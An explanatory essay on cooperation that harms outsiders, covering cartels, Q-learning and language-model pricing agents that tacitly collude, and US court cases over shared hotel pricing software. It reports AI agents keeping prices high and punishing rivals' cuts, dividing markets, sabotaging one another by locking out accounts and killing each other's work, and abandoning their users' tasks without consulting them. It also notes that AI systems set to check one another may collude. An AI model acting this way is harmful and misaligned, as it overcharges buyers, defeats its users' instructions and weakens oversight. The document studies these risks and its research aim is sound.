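# Harmful cooperation: collusion and alliances that exclude or damage third parties

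## How cooperation can harm outsiders: the argument of 2020

Cooperation is joint action that benefits the people who take part, but it can help or harm everyone else. Two shops that share a delivery van may charge their customers less, while two shops that agree to raise their prices make their customers pay more. Harmful cooperation is the kind in which the participants gain and a third party loses, as in the agreement to raise prices. A third party, or outsider, is anyone outside an arrangement who is affected by it, such as a buyer, a rival or the public.

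Much of the vocabulary comes from the study of markets. Collusion is cooperation between parties who are supposed to compete, at the expense of those competition protects. A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to fix prices, limit output or divide markets. Collusion can also happen without any agreement or communication. In tacit collusion, each seller keeps its price up because it expects the others to respond to a cut by cutting theirs.

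In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) made these harms part of a research agenda for artificial intelligence (AI). Seven of the eight authors worked at the AI company DeepMind, and Allan Dafoe was at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. They wrote the paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They mainly argued that AI research had concentrated on the intelligence of single agents (an agent is anything that chooses and acts, such as a program, person or firm). They wanted it to also address cooperative competence, the ability of agents to find and keep arrangements that leave all participants better off. In section 5, they warn that if this research succeeds, cooperative competence can hurt people outside the cooperating group, and that the research may improve skills of coercion as a by-product. They add that cooperation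 often depends on coercion and competition, so it is hard to promote cooperation without promoting them too.

### Exclusion and collusion

Greater cooperative competence by definition benefits the agents who cooperate, but it can harm others. Dafoe and colleagues give several examples. Cryptocurrencies, dark-web markets and the reputation systems attached to them let criminals who have never met cooperate to do business, which harms the rest of society. People also cooperate in rent seeking, where they work to move wealth from society to themselves without producing anything extra. A typical case is a trade association that lobbies for a licence to keep newcomers out. Its members gain what customers lose, and the cost of the lobbying is wasted.

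Bidders in an auction can do the same. Pesendorfer (2000), in *A Study of Collusion in First-Price Auctions*, examined contracts to supply milk to schools in Florida and Texas in the 1980s, where firms in both states were convicted of bid rigging. One cartel divided the market among its members. The other also made side payments to members who refrained from bidding. With enough contracts to share, both methods were nearly optimal for the cartels. The harm can extend beyond a cartel's own customers, because sellers outside the cartel can also charge more once it has raised the going price. These sellers are third parties who gain, but schools that buy from them may overpay.

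In the last example, which is larger and less clear, greater cohesion within one country can endanger its rivals. No rule protects them from this. But a cohesive neighbour might also be a better trading partner, so whether the rivals are harmed or helped depends on what the country does with its cohesion.

Collusion is worse than exclusion in one respect because it suppresses competition, which makes people work harder, brings out information they would rather keep private, and moves resources to where they do most good. Societies therefore forbid students to share answers in an examination and firms to coordinate their prices. Dafoe and colleagues cited work suggesting that pricing programs might collude without communicating. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) later added a case in which the outsiders are the people in charge. Several methods for keeping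 AI safe rely on one AI system to check another, and such a check may fail if the two systems cooperate.

### A cartel and a shared warehouse

For example, suppose that buyers want Q = 10 − P units of a good at price P, and that each unit costs the sellers 2. Buyers' surplus, the difference between what the units are worth to the buyers and what they pay, is then (10 − P)²/2.

If the sellers compete and their goods are identical, anyone who charges more than 2 loses customers to a rival who charges slightly less. The price falls to 2, buyers take 8 units, and their surplus is 32. If the sellers instead form a cartel, they charge 6, the price that maximises their combined profit. They sell 4 units at a margin of 4 and earn 16. Buyers' surplus drops by 24, to 8. The sellers gain 16 of that 24, and no one gains the other 8, which is the surplus lost because buyers no longer buy four units they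 value at more than the cost of making them.

Suppose instead that the same sellers share a warehouse, which cuts the unit cost to 1, and that slightly weak competition between them leaves the price at 1.50. They sell 8.5 units and earn 4.25, and buyers gain about 4.1.

| Arrangement | Unit cost | Price | Sellers' profit | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 2 | 2.00 | 0 | 32 | 32 |
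| Cartel | 2 | 6.00 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Shared warehouse, sellers still compete | 1 | 1.50 | 4.25 | 36.1 | 40.4 |
| Shared warehouse and joint pricing | 1 | 5.50 | 20.25 | 10.1 | 30.4 |

The cartel and the shared warehouse are both forms of cooperation that benefit the sellers, and they differ only in their effect on outsiders. The bottom row of the table shows how easily sharing a warehouse can lead to a cartel. Sellers who share a warehouse would earn most by also setting the price together, at 5.50, and at that price the total is lower than it was before the warehouse was built. An observer who knew only that costs had fallen and profits had risen could not tell whether the buyers were better off.

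### Coercion as a by-product and as a support

Dafoe and colleagues define coercion as an effort to get something from another by threats or force. Coercion draws on the same skills as cooperation. Understanding what another agent wants helps an agent find a deal, but also a weakness to exploit. An agent that learns to send messages others believe, and to spot dishonest ones, has learnt much of what it needs to lie well. Commitment, the ability to bind oneself to a future action, makes both promises and threats believable. Hammond and colleagues point out that extortion by ransomware works better if the hacker can also credibly promise to restore the victim's data after payment.

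Coercion also supports much cooperation. People keep contracts partly because a court will punish them if they don't, and many believe a state can't function without a monopoly on violence. Competition can help agents learn to cooperate, and rivalry between groups is plausibly one of the main reasons humans and other organisms learned to cooperate within them. If AI agents learn cooperation best under the same pressure, developers who want cooperative agents may have to train them in conditions where they also learn to fight.

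### Is broad cooperative competence beneficial?

Dafoe and colleagues weigh these concerns against the "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial", which holds that large increases in cooperative competence tend, on balance, to improve welfare broadly if many agents share in them. They offer it as a baseline and support it with two theoretical arguments and one from history.

The first argument is that the direct effect of better cooperation is good by definition, while exclusion is only a second-order effect, and that when the gains are widespread the direct effects will often be larger in total. But a second-order effect can be the larger one. In the example above, the cartel gains 16 directly and the side effect is a loss of 24. The argument therefore depends on the gains being widespread. If the buyers become as good at cooperating as the sellers, they can offer the sellers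 20 to go back to a price of 2. Ending the cartel is worth 24 to the buyers and costs the sellers 16, so each side comes out 4 ahead and the total returns to 32. This is probably the best case for the hypothesis, because if everyone can bargain, outsiders become insiders. But the buyers end up with 12, where competition gave them 32 without any such payment, and the sellers have learnt that forming a cartel is profitable.

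Even that remedy is doubtful when the gains go to a few people or the outsiders are many. Four sellers gain 4 each from the cartel, while a thousand buyers lose 0.024 each, and hardly any of them would make an effort to get it back. Some outsiders cannot bargain at all because they are absent. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, found that when AI agents did each other favours on tasks that contained a trap, 43.7% of the completed favours harmed an absent team, although a safe alternative existed every time. Dafoe and colleagues concede that the strength of the argument depends on the social context and on which kind of competence increases.

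They next argue that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out. If two chess players both train, neither wins much more often than before, whereas if two people both get better at cooperating, the benefits add up. The gains in coercive skill cancel only if both sides train about equally, since a player who trains alone does win more. The authors acknowledge that the argument also fits coercion that transfers wealth better than coercion that destroys things. For destructive threats they rely on deterrence, and argue that nuclear weapons have not brought more destruction because the leaders who have them hold back.

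That is the weakest step, because deterrence makes a catastrophe less likely but not impossible, and the size of the catastrophe matters too. If the yearly chance of a war falls from one in ten to one in a hundred while the war becomes a hundred times as destructive, the expected loss rises tenfold. The nuclear record covers only one world over a few generations, so it is weak evidence about rare events. Being better able to commit to threats may also make matters worse. Hammond and colleagues describe Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a Soviet system built to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. Such a threat deters because it is hard to call off, which would also make a false alarm disastrous.

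Failed coercion also does harm in milder settings. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inter-Agent Influence* that when AI agents negotiated meeting times as equals, breakdowns in the talks largely offset the gains from coercion. Because of these breakdowns, both sides also missed deals they could have made.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) studies a way to make threats less destructive when they are carried out. In its example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob gives his AI agent a surrogate goal of preventing Alice from burning $100, which it must weigh as heavily as preventing the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way, and Bob's business is unharmed if she carries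 out the threat. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios to test whether agents driven by language models would treat the two threats alike. A plain instruction worked poorly. Further training of the model worked much better, and so did a procedure in which the model first detects the substitute threat, then translates it into the ordinary one, and then answers that in a fresh context. The method only works if Alice believes that the agent has the surrogate goal. Even then, she may waste her $100 and the agent may give in, but the method can move some threats from the destructive kind towards the kind for which the cancelling argument is plausible.

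The historical argument is that large cooperative structures seem to have done better than small parasitic or quarrelling ones. Single cells joined into multicellular organisms, and some organisms into colonies; tribes gave way to cities, then to territorial states and global trade. But these examples are all survivors. To judge whether cooperation on a larger scale is usually beneficial, one would also need to consider the federations and empires that fell apart, and to measure success by something other than survival. A state that conquers its neighbours counts as a larger cooperative structure, and the neighbours' losses do not show up in the trend. The argument is also in some tension with the 2020 paper's account of the third downside, according to which competition between groups plausibly drove these same transitions. If so, the record is evidence for both cooperation within groups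 and conflict between them, and the losers of that conflict are the outsiders at issue.

None of this refutes the hypothesis, which claims only a tendency. It does mean that "broadly distributed" carries most of the weight.

### Skills that favour cooperation over coercion

The hypothesis may hold for some cooperative skills even if it is doubtful for cooperative skills in general. Dafoe and colleagues suggest a few candidates. One is cheap talk, meaning messages that take no resources to send and bind nobody, because an agent can ignore a channel that doesn't benefit it. Others are trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that verifies observations, which may help honesty more than deceit. Commitments that several parties make together, such as legal contracts, may be safer than commitments that one party makes alone, probably because a contract needs the other side's consent and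 a threat does not.

These reasons apply to the people in the conversation, not to outsiders. A buyer cannot avoid harm by ignoring what two sellers say to each other, or by refusing to sign a contract that is only between them. *Collusion through Communication in Auctions* reports "dramatic effects" on bidding and results in laboratory experiments that let people talk before sealed-bid auctions, although nothing they said was binding. The 2020 paper describes reputation systems both as a candidate for a safe skill and as one of the tools that help criminals trade.

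*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of getting AI agents to cooperate in games where each does better by being selfish: repeated play, reputation, a mediator who acts for those who delegate to it, and contracts with payments between players. Mediators and contracts worked best. The paper also proves that each mechanism can turn any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game into an equilibrium of the new game. (An equilibrium is a state in which no player gains by changing only its own choice.) This condition covers only the players, not outsiders. If the players are two sellers setting prices, the proof applies to a cartel price that harms their customers, just as it applies to a public good.

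Researchers in the field have mostly responded by trying to be selective about which cooperative skills they develop. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity whose trustees include Dafoe and his co-author Thore Graepel, favours work on skills that raise welfare in a wide range of settings over work on skills equally useful for manipulation or threats. Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argued for this "differential progress" in 2022, in the foundation's seminar series *New Directions in Cooperative AI*. It remains unclear whether this can be done, and the foundation invites research on the question in a funding call, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, which also separates what a system can do from what it tends to do. Hammond and colleagues want to be similarly selective about commitment, which they call "dual-use", but accept that nobody will be able to isolate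 the good uses entirely.

In *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli of the foundation proposes smaller steps, measuring traits one at a time. These include how well an agent can coerce, whether it favours some partners over others, and how it reasons about which coalitions to join. She does not sort the traits into good and bad, because that depends on the agent's other traits and on where people use it. For example, an agent that is good at choosing allies could help build either a cartel or a buyers' club.

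Another option is to change the definition. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) defines cooperation as the negotiation by which a society selects beneficial equilibria and avoids harmful ones. If the buyers belong to the society, the cartel in the example no longer counts as cooperating, as it did under the 2020 definition. The newer definition considers outsiders from the start, but it requires deciding who belongs to the society, and how to weigh a seller's gain against a buyer's loss, before calling any arrangement cooperative.

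## Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

Many sellers use software to set their prices. Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, found that over a third of the vendors of more than 1,600 best-selling items had automated their pricing by 2015. If two such programs, each built only to earn as much as it can for its owner, learnt to collude tacitly, buyers would pay about as much as they would to a cartel. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used simulated markets to test whether this can happen.

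### How the programs learn

The basic market has two sellers with similar but not identical products, which cost 1 per unit to make. In each period, both programs set a price at the same time, buyers choose one of the products or neither, and each program receives its profit. The competitive price, at which neither seller could gain by changing only its own price, is about 1.47. The monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' combined profit, is about 1.93. The programs can choose among 15 evenly spaced prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price.

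The programs use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program keeps an estimated value for each action in each situation and updates it with experience. Here an action is a price. A situation is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the previous period, which is all that a program remembers. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 situations with 15 possible prices in each, so each program has a table of 3,375 values. Each value estimates the total profit that will follow from choosing that price in that situation, with later profit counting for less. After each period the program updates one entry:

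new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best next value)

The learning rate α controls how far a single experience moves the estimate. The discount factor δ is the weight on profit one period later. The "best next value" is the highest value in the table for the situation the program has just reached. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, the old value is 5.0, the profit is 0.3 and the best next value is 5.2. The latest experience is then worth 0.3 + 0.95 × 5.2 = 5.24, and the new value is 0.85 × 5.0 + 0.15 × 5.24, or about 5.04.

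Because of the last term, a price that earns little today can still get a high value if it leads to good profits later. A program could therefore learn to pass up a quick gain from undercutting its rival. It picks prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the price with the highest value. It has no information about demand and no instruction to collude.

### What Calvano and colleagues found

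They measured the outcome by the profit gain, Δ, which shows how far profits have moved from the competitive level (0) to the monopoly level (1, or 100%):

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

In this market each seller earns about 0.22 per period at the competitive price and 0.34 at the monopoly price, so a Δ of 85% means a profit of about 0.32.

Calvano and colleagues tested every combination of 100 learning rates and 100 speeds at which random choice fades out, with 1,000 sessions for each. A session ended when neither program's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods. Across the grid, the average Δ was between 70% and 90%. At the setting they studied most closely, it was 85%. If both sellers charge the same price, a Δ of 85% corresponds to a price of about 1.77. At that price, buyers lose about 0.26 per period and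 the sellers together gain about 0.19, so the outsiders lose more than the participants gain, as with the cartel in the earlier example.

Δ fell to 64% with three sellers and to 56% with four. Economists expect collusion to get harder as sellers are added, and in many laboratory experiments people rarely manage it with three sellers and almost never with four. Unequal costs reduced Δ only modestly. A seller that entered and left the market at random was the biggest obstacle. It brought Δ below 60% and often made price cuts profitable.

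Tacit collusion depends on the threat of retaliation, so high prices alone don't prove it. The programs may instead have failed to learn that a lower price would be more profitable. Calvano and colleagues tested for this in two ways.

First, the researchers forced one trained program to cut its price for a single period and then let both carry on as they had learnt. The rival responded by cutting its own price, for example by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, if both had been charging 1.78. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In over 95% of cases the forced cut was unprofitable, because the profit lost during the price war exceeded the gain from undercutting. After a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further before recovering, which is hard to explain if prices were just drifting back to a resting point.

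Other experiments removed the programs' ability or incentive to collude. A program without memory can't respond to a price cut, and a program that gives no weight to the future has no incentive to avoid such a response. In both cases the rational course is to price competitively. The memoryless programs came close to doing so. For short-sighted programs, Δ fell to 16% when the discount factor was 0.35, and the coarse list of prices could account for up to 12 points of that. (Δ rose slightly at still lower discount factors, which the paper attributes to a side effect on the speed of learning.) The programs mostly found the profitable price cuts when no punishment stood in the way, so the high prices of the patient programs with memory probably depend on punishment and are not just a result of bad learning.

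### How long it takes, and with whom

The programs learned very slowly. At the middle of the parameter grid, they needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years at one price change every five minutes. Profits began to rise well before the end, but a firm would still have to accept years of partly random prices.

A firm might avoid this by training its program in a simulation first. Calvano and colleagues tested the idea by pairing trained programs with new partners. Δ dropped from 85% to about 20%, so most of what a program had learnt was specific to its original rival. The new pairs then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, although they ended up somewhat below the old level. Training in advance therefore shortens later learning, but it doesn't produce a program that can collude with any new rival from the start.

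### Collusion or failed learning?

Some economists doubt that these simulations show a real threat. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) examined how the algorithm works and saw "no immediate reason for alarm". The published version argues that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's own objective. With a discount factor of 0.95, a firm values profit 100 periods away at about 0.6% of the same profit today, so it would hardly care what happens after 850,000 periods. The paper also objects that the simulations commit all competitors to the same algorithm.

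Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, showed that pricing programs can appear to collude because they stop trying other prices before they have found the better ones. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, found that prices depend a great deal on how the programs learn. Some of their programs kept prices well above cost even when they gave no weight to future profit, so the threat of retaliation can't have been the reason. Programs that also calculated what they would have earned at other prices learnt to compete.

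In *Algorithmic collusion*, a reply to Asker and colleagues, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) called high prices without a punishment scheme "spurious" collusion. They compared two kinds of pricing program in a market with identical products, where a unit costs 1 and buyers will pay up to 2. The first kind started with estimates that were much too high for every price, so it lowered its estimate for each price it tried and moved on to another. The second kind tried prices at random. Without memory, the first kind settled well above cost, while the second almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. When programs of the second kind had a memory and were patient enough, they earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit and punished price cuts.

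The reply makes a good case that both kinds of collusion exist and that the 2020 result is mostly the genuine kind. It answers the complaint about time less well, although it cites work by Frick in which a different type of learning program colluded much faster. It also acknowledges Epivent and Lambin's point that the programs of 2020, oddly, punish a rival for raising its price as well as for cutting it. Some strategies in the theory of collusion do this too, but part of the "punishment" could instead be a response to any unfamiliar situation.

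Buyers pay the same high price whether pricing programs have learnt to collude or have failed to learn, but the price is likely to last longer if they collude. If the programs have failed to learn, a seller with better software can profit by undercutting the others, and prices should fall. If they have learnt to collude, better software wouldn't help, because no price cut would be profitable. Competition authorities would then face high prices that the market doesn't correct, without the kind of agreement the law usually requires.

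### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides the main field evidence, from German petrol stations. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017. Nobody publishes which stations use it, so the researchers inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices. Margins rose by about 9% at adopting stations with local competitors but didn't rise at those without. In local markets with two stations, margins stayed the same if only one adopted the software and rose if both did, by 28% according to the 2020 version of the study.

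*Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) objects that studies like this can't separate collusion from better pricing, since a firm may adopt a better model of its customers alongside a program that learns. But a better model should also raise margins at stations that have no competitors, or whose only competitor still sets prices by hand, and margins at those stations didn't rise. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, but the study had no access to the software and couldn't determine how. The programs may have learnt to punish price cuts, or they may have reacted so quickly that undercutting stopped being worthwhile.

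### Language models as sellers

Language models avoid the problem of slow learning because they are already trained on a huge amount of text. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put OpenAI's GPT-4 in charge of each seller in the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues had used. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. In each period, a model received prices and its own results from up to 100 past periods, plus plans it had written for itself. It couldn't send messages to its rival. In runs of only 300 periods, prices ended up above the competitive level.

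Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices. One version stressed avoiding anything that would undermine profit, and another pointed out that a lower price can sell more units. Prices were higher under the first, sometimes even above the monopoly price. Many of the models' written plans mentioned avoiding a price war. To check whether such text affected prices, the researchers reset runs to an earlier point and inserted plans that expressed this concern. Prices rose when they ran the models again from that point.

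In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and found a weaker effect. Under the first wording, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. Under the second wording, the average price was below the competitive price. Of the remedies Garra tested, a warning in the instructions lowered prices but left some above the competitive level, while deducting expected legal damages from the sellers' profits brought prices close to that level.

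Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested a market with four sellers and compared models from four companies, with 20 runs of 200 periods for each combination. The models were the cheapest each company offered, with reasoning set to the minimum, so the results may not apply to stronger models. The competitive price in this market is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

| Sellers | Δ | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
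|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

The GPT row shows that a low Δ doesn't always mean the sellers competed. The GPT sellers captured none of the monopoly rent, the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, because in most runs their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that they lost too many customers. Buyers were worse off than under a well-run cartel. Something similar happened in four of the Gemini runs, where all four sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00.

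It is also unclear whether the threat of retaliation kept the successful models' prices high. After the first 30 periods, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini sellers cut their own price in the next period only 22% of the time and Claude sellers 18%. By Lee's figures, a seller that dropped its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at the monopoly price would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. If the others seldom retaliated, the models were passing up a profitable cut. But many of the recorded undercuts may have been only a few cents, and a large one might have drawn a stronger response.

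Other experiments suggest that collusion between language models is easily disrupted. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025), two patient sellers running on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, charged about 22% more than the competitive price. This markup fell to 10% when one seller was told to care only about the short term, and to 7% when one had less access to its rival's past prices. The markup was 36% with three sellers, but only 11% with four and 3% with five. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference (21%), because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

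Lee's results partly fit this. The market with one model from each company was close to competitive, but the mixture of Gemini and Claude earned more than either did alone. Differences between sellers therefore don't always protect buyers. They seem to help buyers when they make a rival hard to predict or a price cut hard to detect, but they can hurt them when one seller naturally leads.

Whether language models keep prices high also depends on what information they see and how often they act. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that models could sustain high prices when they set one price every period and saw the full record of their rivals' prices, even with identical products, where most simpler learning programs end up pricing near cost. Models that worked from summaries of their own profits, and only occasionally updated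 a set of probabilities for different prices, moved towards the competitive price. An authority that checked only the model and its instructions could easily miss the effect of these conditions.

### Harms other than high prices

Agents can also harm outsiders by dividing a market or by sabotaging one another. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, by Lin and colleagues (2024), two firms run by language models chose how much of two goods to produce, and each withdrew from the good that the other could make more cheaply. This may save on production costs, but it leaves buyers of each good with one main seller. *Institutional AI*, by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), retested this setting and found severe collusion in 50% of runs. A written ban in the models' instructions did not reliably reduce collusion, but an outside system that monitored the market and imposed penalties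 cut the figure to 5.6%. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes price coordination and sabotage in separate experiments. In a pricing game with three to eight sellers, agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and agents without one used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny. In a software project, three agents told to rewrite the same program in three different languages locked one another out of accounts and wrote scripts that kept shutting down the others' work. Newer models reached a truce more often, and Claude Mythos 5 did so in 98% of runs. In several of these, the agents held a contest to see which version ran fastest, and the losers dropped the tasks their users had given them. This was probably better than continued sabotage, but the agents did not involve those users in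 the decision.

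## Rival hotels and landlords using the same pricing software

High prices alone don't break US competition law, even if every seller in a market charges them. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, and courts read those words as requiring an agreement. This makes the law hard to apply when two hotels each buy a pricing program from the same company and charge what it recommends. The hotels may not have agreed on anything with each other, but their guests can end up paying as much as if the hotels had plainly agreed on room rates over the phone.

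### How courts infer an agreement

Every contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply Section 1 only to unreasonable restraints. They treat price fixing between competitors as unreasonable in itself and don't ask whether it did harm in the particular case. They judge most other restraints under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Rivals can charge similar prices without agreeing to do so. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road may raise their prices on the same day because each owner can read the other's sign. Lawyers call this parallel conduct, and it is lawful even when both owners do it knowingly.

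Competitors can agree without speaking to each other. In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, each competitor (a spoke) deals with a common partner (the hub), and the agreement among the competitors is the rim. Suppose a wholesaler asks five shops to charge at least $10 for a toy. If each shop says yes for its own reasons, the wholesaler has five separate deals. But if each says yes because the wholesaler has assured it that the other four will too, the shops have formed a rim and fixed a price.

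Conspirators seldom leave a written agreement, so courts let plaintiffs rely on circumstantial evidence. Parallel conduct alone is not enough, and plaintiffs also need "plus factors", facts that make an agreement more likely than independent choice. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, listed three in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026): a motive to fix prices, conduct that would be irrational in a competitive market, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as an exchange of assurances. In a market with few sellers, the first two can be very weak evidence, because they fit tacit collusion as well as they fit an agreement.

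### The Atlantic City hotels

In Cornish-Adebiyi, guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels accuse the hotels of fixing room rates through Rainmaker, a set of pricing programs that the software company Cendyn has owned since 2019. The guests say Rainmaker continuously receives current prices and occupancy, which are not public, from each hotel's own records. They say it processes these together with the same data from competing hotels, calculates "optimal" rates several times a day, and loads them into each hotel's booking system. The hotels can refuse a rate, but the guests allege that Cendyn told them to refuse only in "need and extreme circumstances" and scored each hotel on how often it refused.

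The guests also allege that the hotels charged the recommended rate 90% of the time. That number seems to come from Cendyn's marketing, and nobody has yet established how often these hotels followed the software. Hotels could also accept most recommendations without colluding, because the advice was good.

According to state figures, the hotels' occupancy fell by 8% between 2017 and 2019 while their room revenue rose by about 22%. In 2022 they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them, while US consumer prices rose by about 14%. One of the hotels, the Hard Rock, opened only in 2018 and was an exception, as its prices showed no clear trend and its occupancy mostly rose.

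A federal trial court dismissed the guests' case in 2024 because it could not find an agreement among the hotels. They had signed up for the software one by one over fourteen years, which did little to suggest a joint plan, and they could still set their own prices. In the court's view, the guests also had not shown that Cendyn pooled the hotels' data.

On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit reversed the dismissal. It reasoned that the staggered dates mattered little because the guests were complaining about how the hotels used the software from 2018, when all of them had it. The hotels' power to refuse a rate also mattered little, since competitors fix a price by agreeing on it, whether or not they always stick to it. The court found that the guests had repeatedly alleged that the hotels' data was pooled, and that each hotel knew the others were supplying confidential figures too. It said the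 guests couldn't be expected to explain secret software in more detail before they had any right to inspect it. The judges also noted that a former Cendyn executive had urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom" when competition became fierce.

The court gave most weight to casinos' reliance on gambling, which brought in about 72% of the industry's revenue in 2017, while rooms brought in only 11%. An empty room therefore costs a hotel both the room rate and whatever the guest would have lost at the tables. A hotel with falling occupancy should want to cut its rates, unless it knows that its rivals won't cut theirs. The judges wrote that they could think of no explanation other than collusion. That seems too strong, because the hotels may have found that guests attracted by cheap rooms gamble very little, in which case higher rates could be profitable even for a hotel acting alone.

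The ruling only allows the case to proceed. At this stage judges must take the guests' allegations as true, and the court said it was assuming nothing about how Rainmaker actually works. The guests now have to find evidence.

### The Las Vegas hotels

A similar case over the same software had failed a year earlier. Hotel guests in Las Vegas had sued Cendyn and several hotel owners, and in August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal of their claims. Judge Bea's opinion in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025) includes the same boast about 90% acceptance. But the Las Vegas guests did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and Judge Bea wrote in a footnote that the analysis might change if they had.

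The two cases differ mainly on whether Rainmaker pooled hotels' confidential data. Both concern the same product, so the answer should be the same in both unless Cendyn set it up differently in the two cities. Neither court has seen the evidence. If Rainmaker kept each hotel's data separate, the Atlantic City case loses much of its support.

The cases also differ in what the guests argued. On appeal, the Las Vegas plaintiffs dropped their hub-and-spoke claim and attacked only the licences between Cendyn and each hotel, which they said had together raised prices. With no alleged agreement among the hotels to consider, Bea treated the licences as ordinary sales contracts. They required a hotel to pay for the software but left it free to set its own prices and buy rival products. The law firm Arnold & Porter concludes in *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) that the two courts applied much the same law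 to different allegations. In April 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the Las Vegas case.

The two courts seem to disagree about whether it is suspicious for hotels to give up full occupancy in favour of higher rates. The Las Vegas guests complained that the software had led hotels to do this, but Bea saw nothing suspicious in it, since firms normally try to maximise profit. The court in the Atlantic City case treated the same shift as a reason to suspect collusion.

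The American Antitrust Institute, a group that favours strong enforcement, objects that the Las Vegas ruling exempts shared pricing software from scrutiny under the rule of reason, although experts agree that such software can raise prices. The worry is reasonable even where no confidential data are pooled or passed on, because a supplier that serves most of the hotels in a town could raise revenue for all of them by recommending higher rates to each.

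### The defence of shared software

Competitors buy many things from the same supplier, including advice. Bea imagines a research firm that tells several Las Vegas hotels that their guests like to sleep late. The hotels might all start selling late check-out, and prices might rise, but each hotel would want to win guests from the others as much as before. The International Center for Law & Economics, which supported the Atlantic City hotels in court, asked whether petrol stations that use the same spreadsheet formulas are also breaking the law. The Third Circuit accepted the warning but answered that a spreadsheet doesn't collect rivals' secrets and use them to set everyone's prices.

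Good forecasts may even make collusion harder. Miklós-Thal and Tucker (2019) found in *Collusion by Algorithm* that better predictions of demand increase each firm's temptation to undercut when customers are likely to pay a lot. Suppose two hotels compete each week for a guest who will pay up to $200 in a busy week and $40 in a quiet one. Busy and quiet weeks are equally common, and filling a room costs nothing. The hotels collude by charging the same price, so each has an even chance of getting the guest. If one undercuts the other, the collusion ends and future profits disappear. Each hotel values its total future profits from colluding at one and a half times its average weekly profit.

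| | Without forecasts | With forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Price under collusion | $200 every week | $200 if busy, $40 if quiet |
| Each hotel's average weekly profit | $50 | $60 |
| Most a hotel can gain by undercutting once | $50 | $100 |
| Value of the future profit it gives up | $75 | $90 |

Without forecasts, a hotel that undercuts gains $50 on average and gives up $75, so it doesn't. With forecasts it can wait for a busy week, gain $100 and give up $90, and the collusion breaks down. (The hotels might rescue part of it by charging less than $200 in busy weeks, but then guests benefit too.)

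This argument applies to software that predicts what customers will pay, and it assumes that each hotel then chooses its own price. It is a much weaker defence of a program that also has access to rivals' confidential bookings and sets nine out of ten prices.

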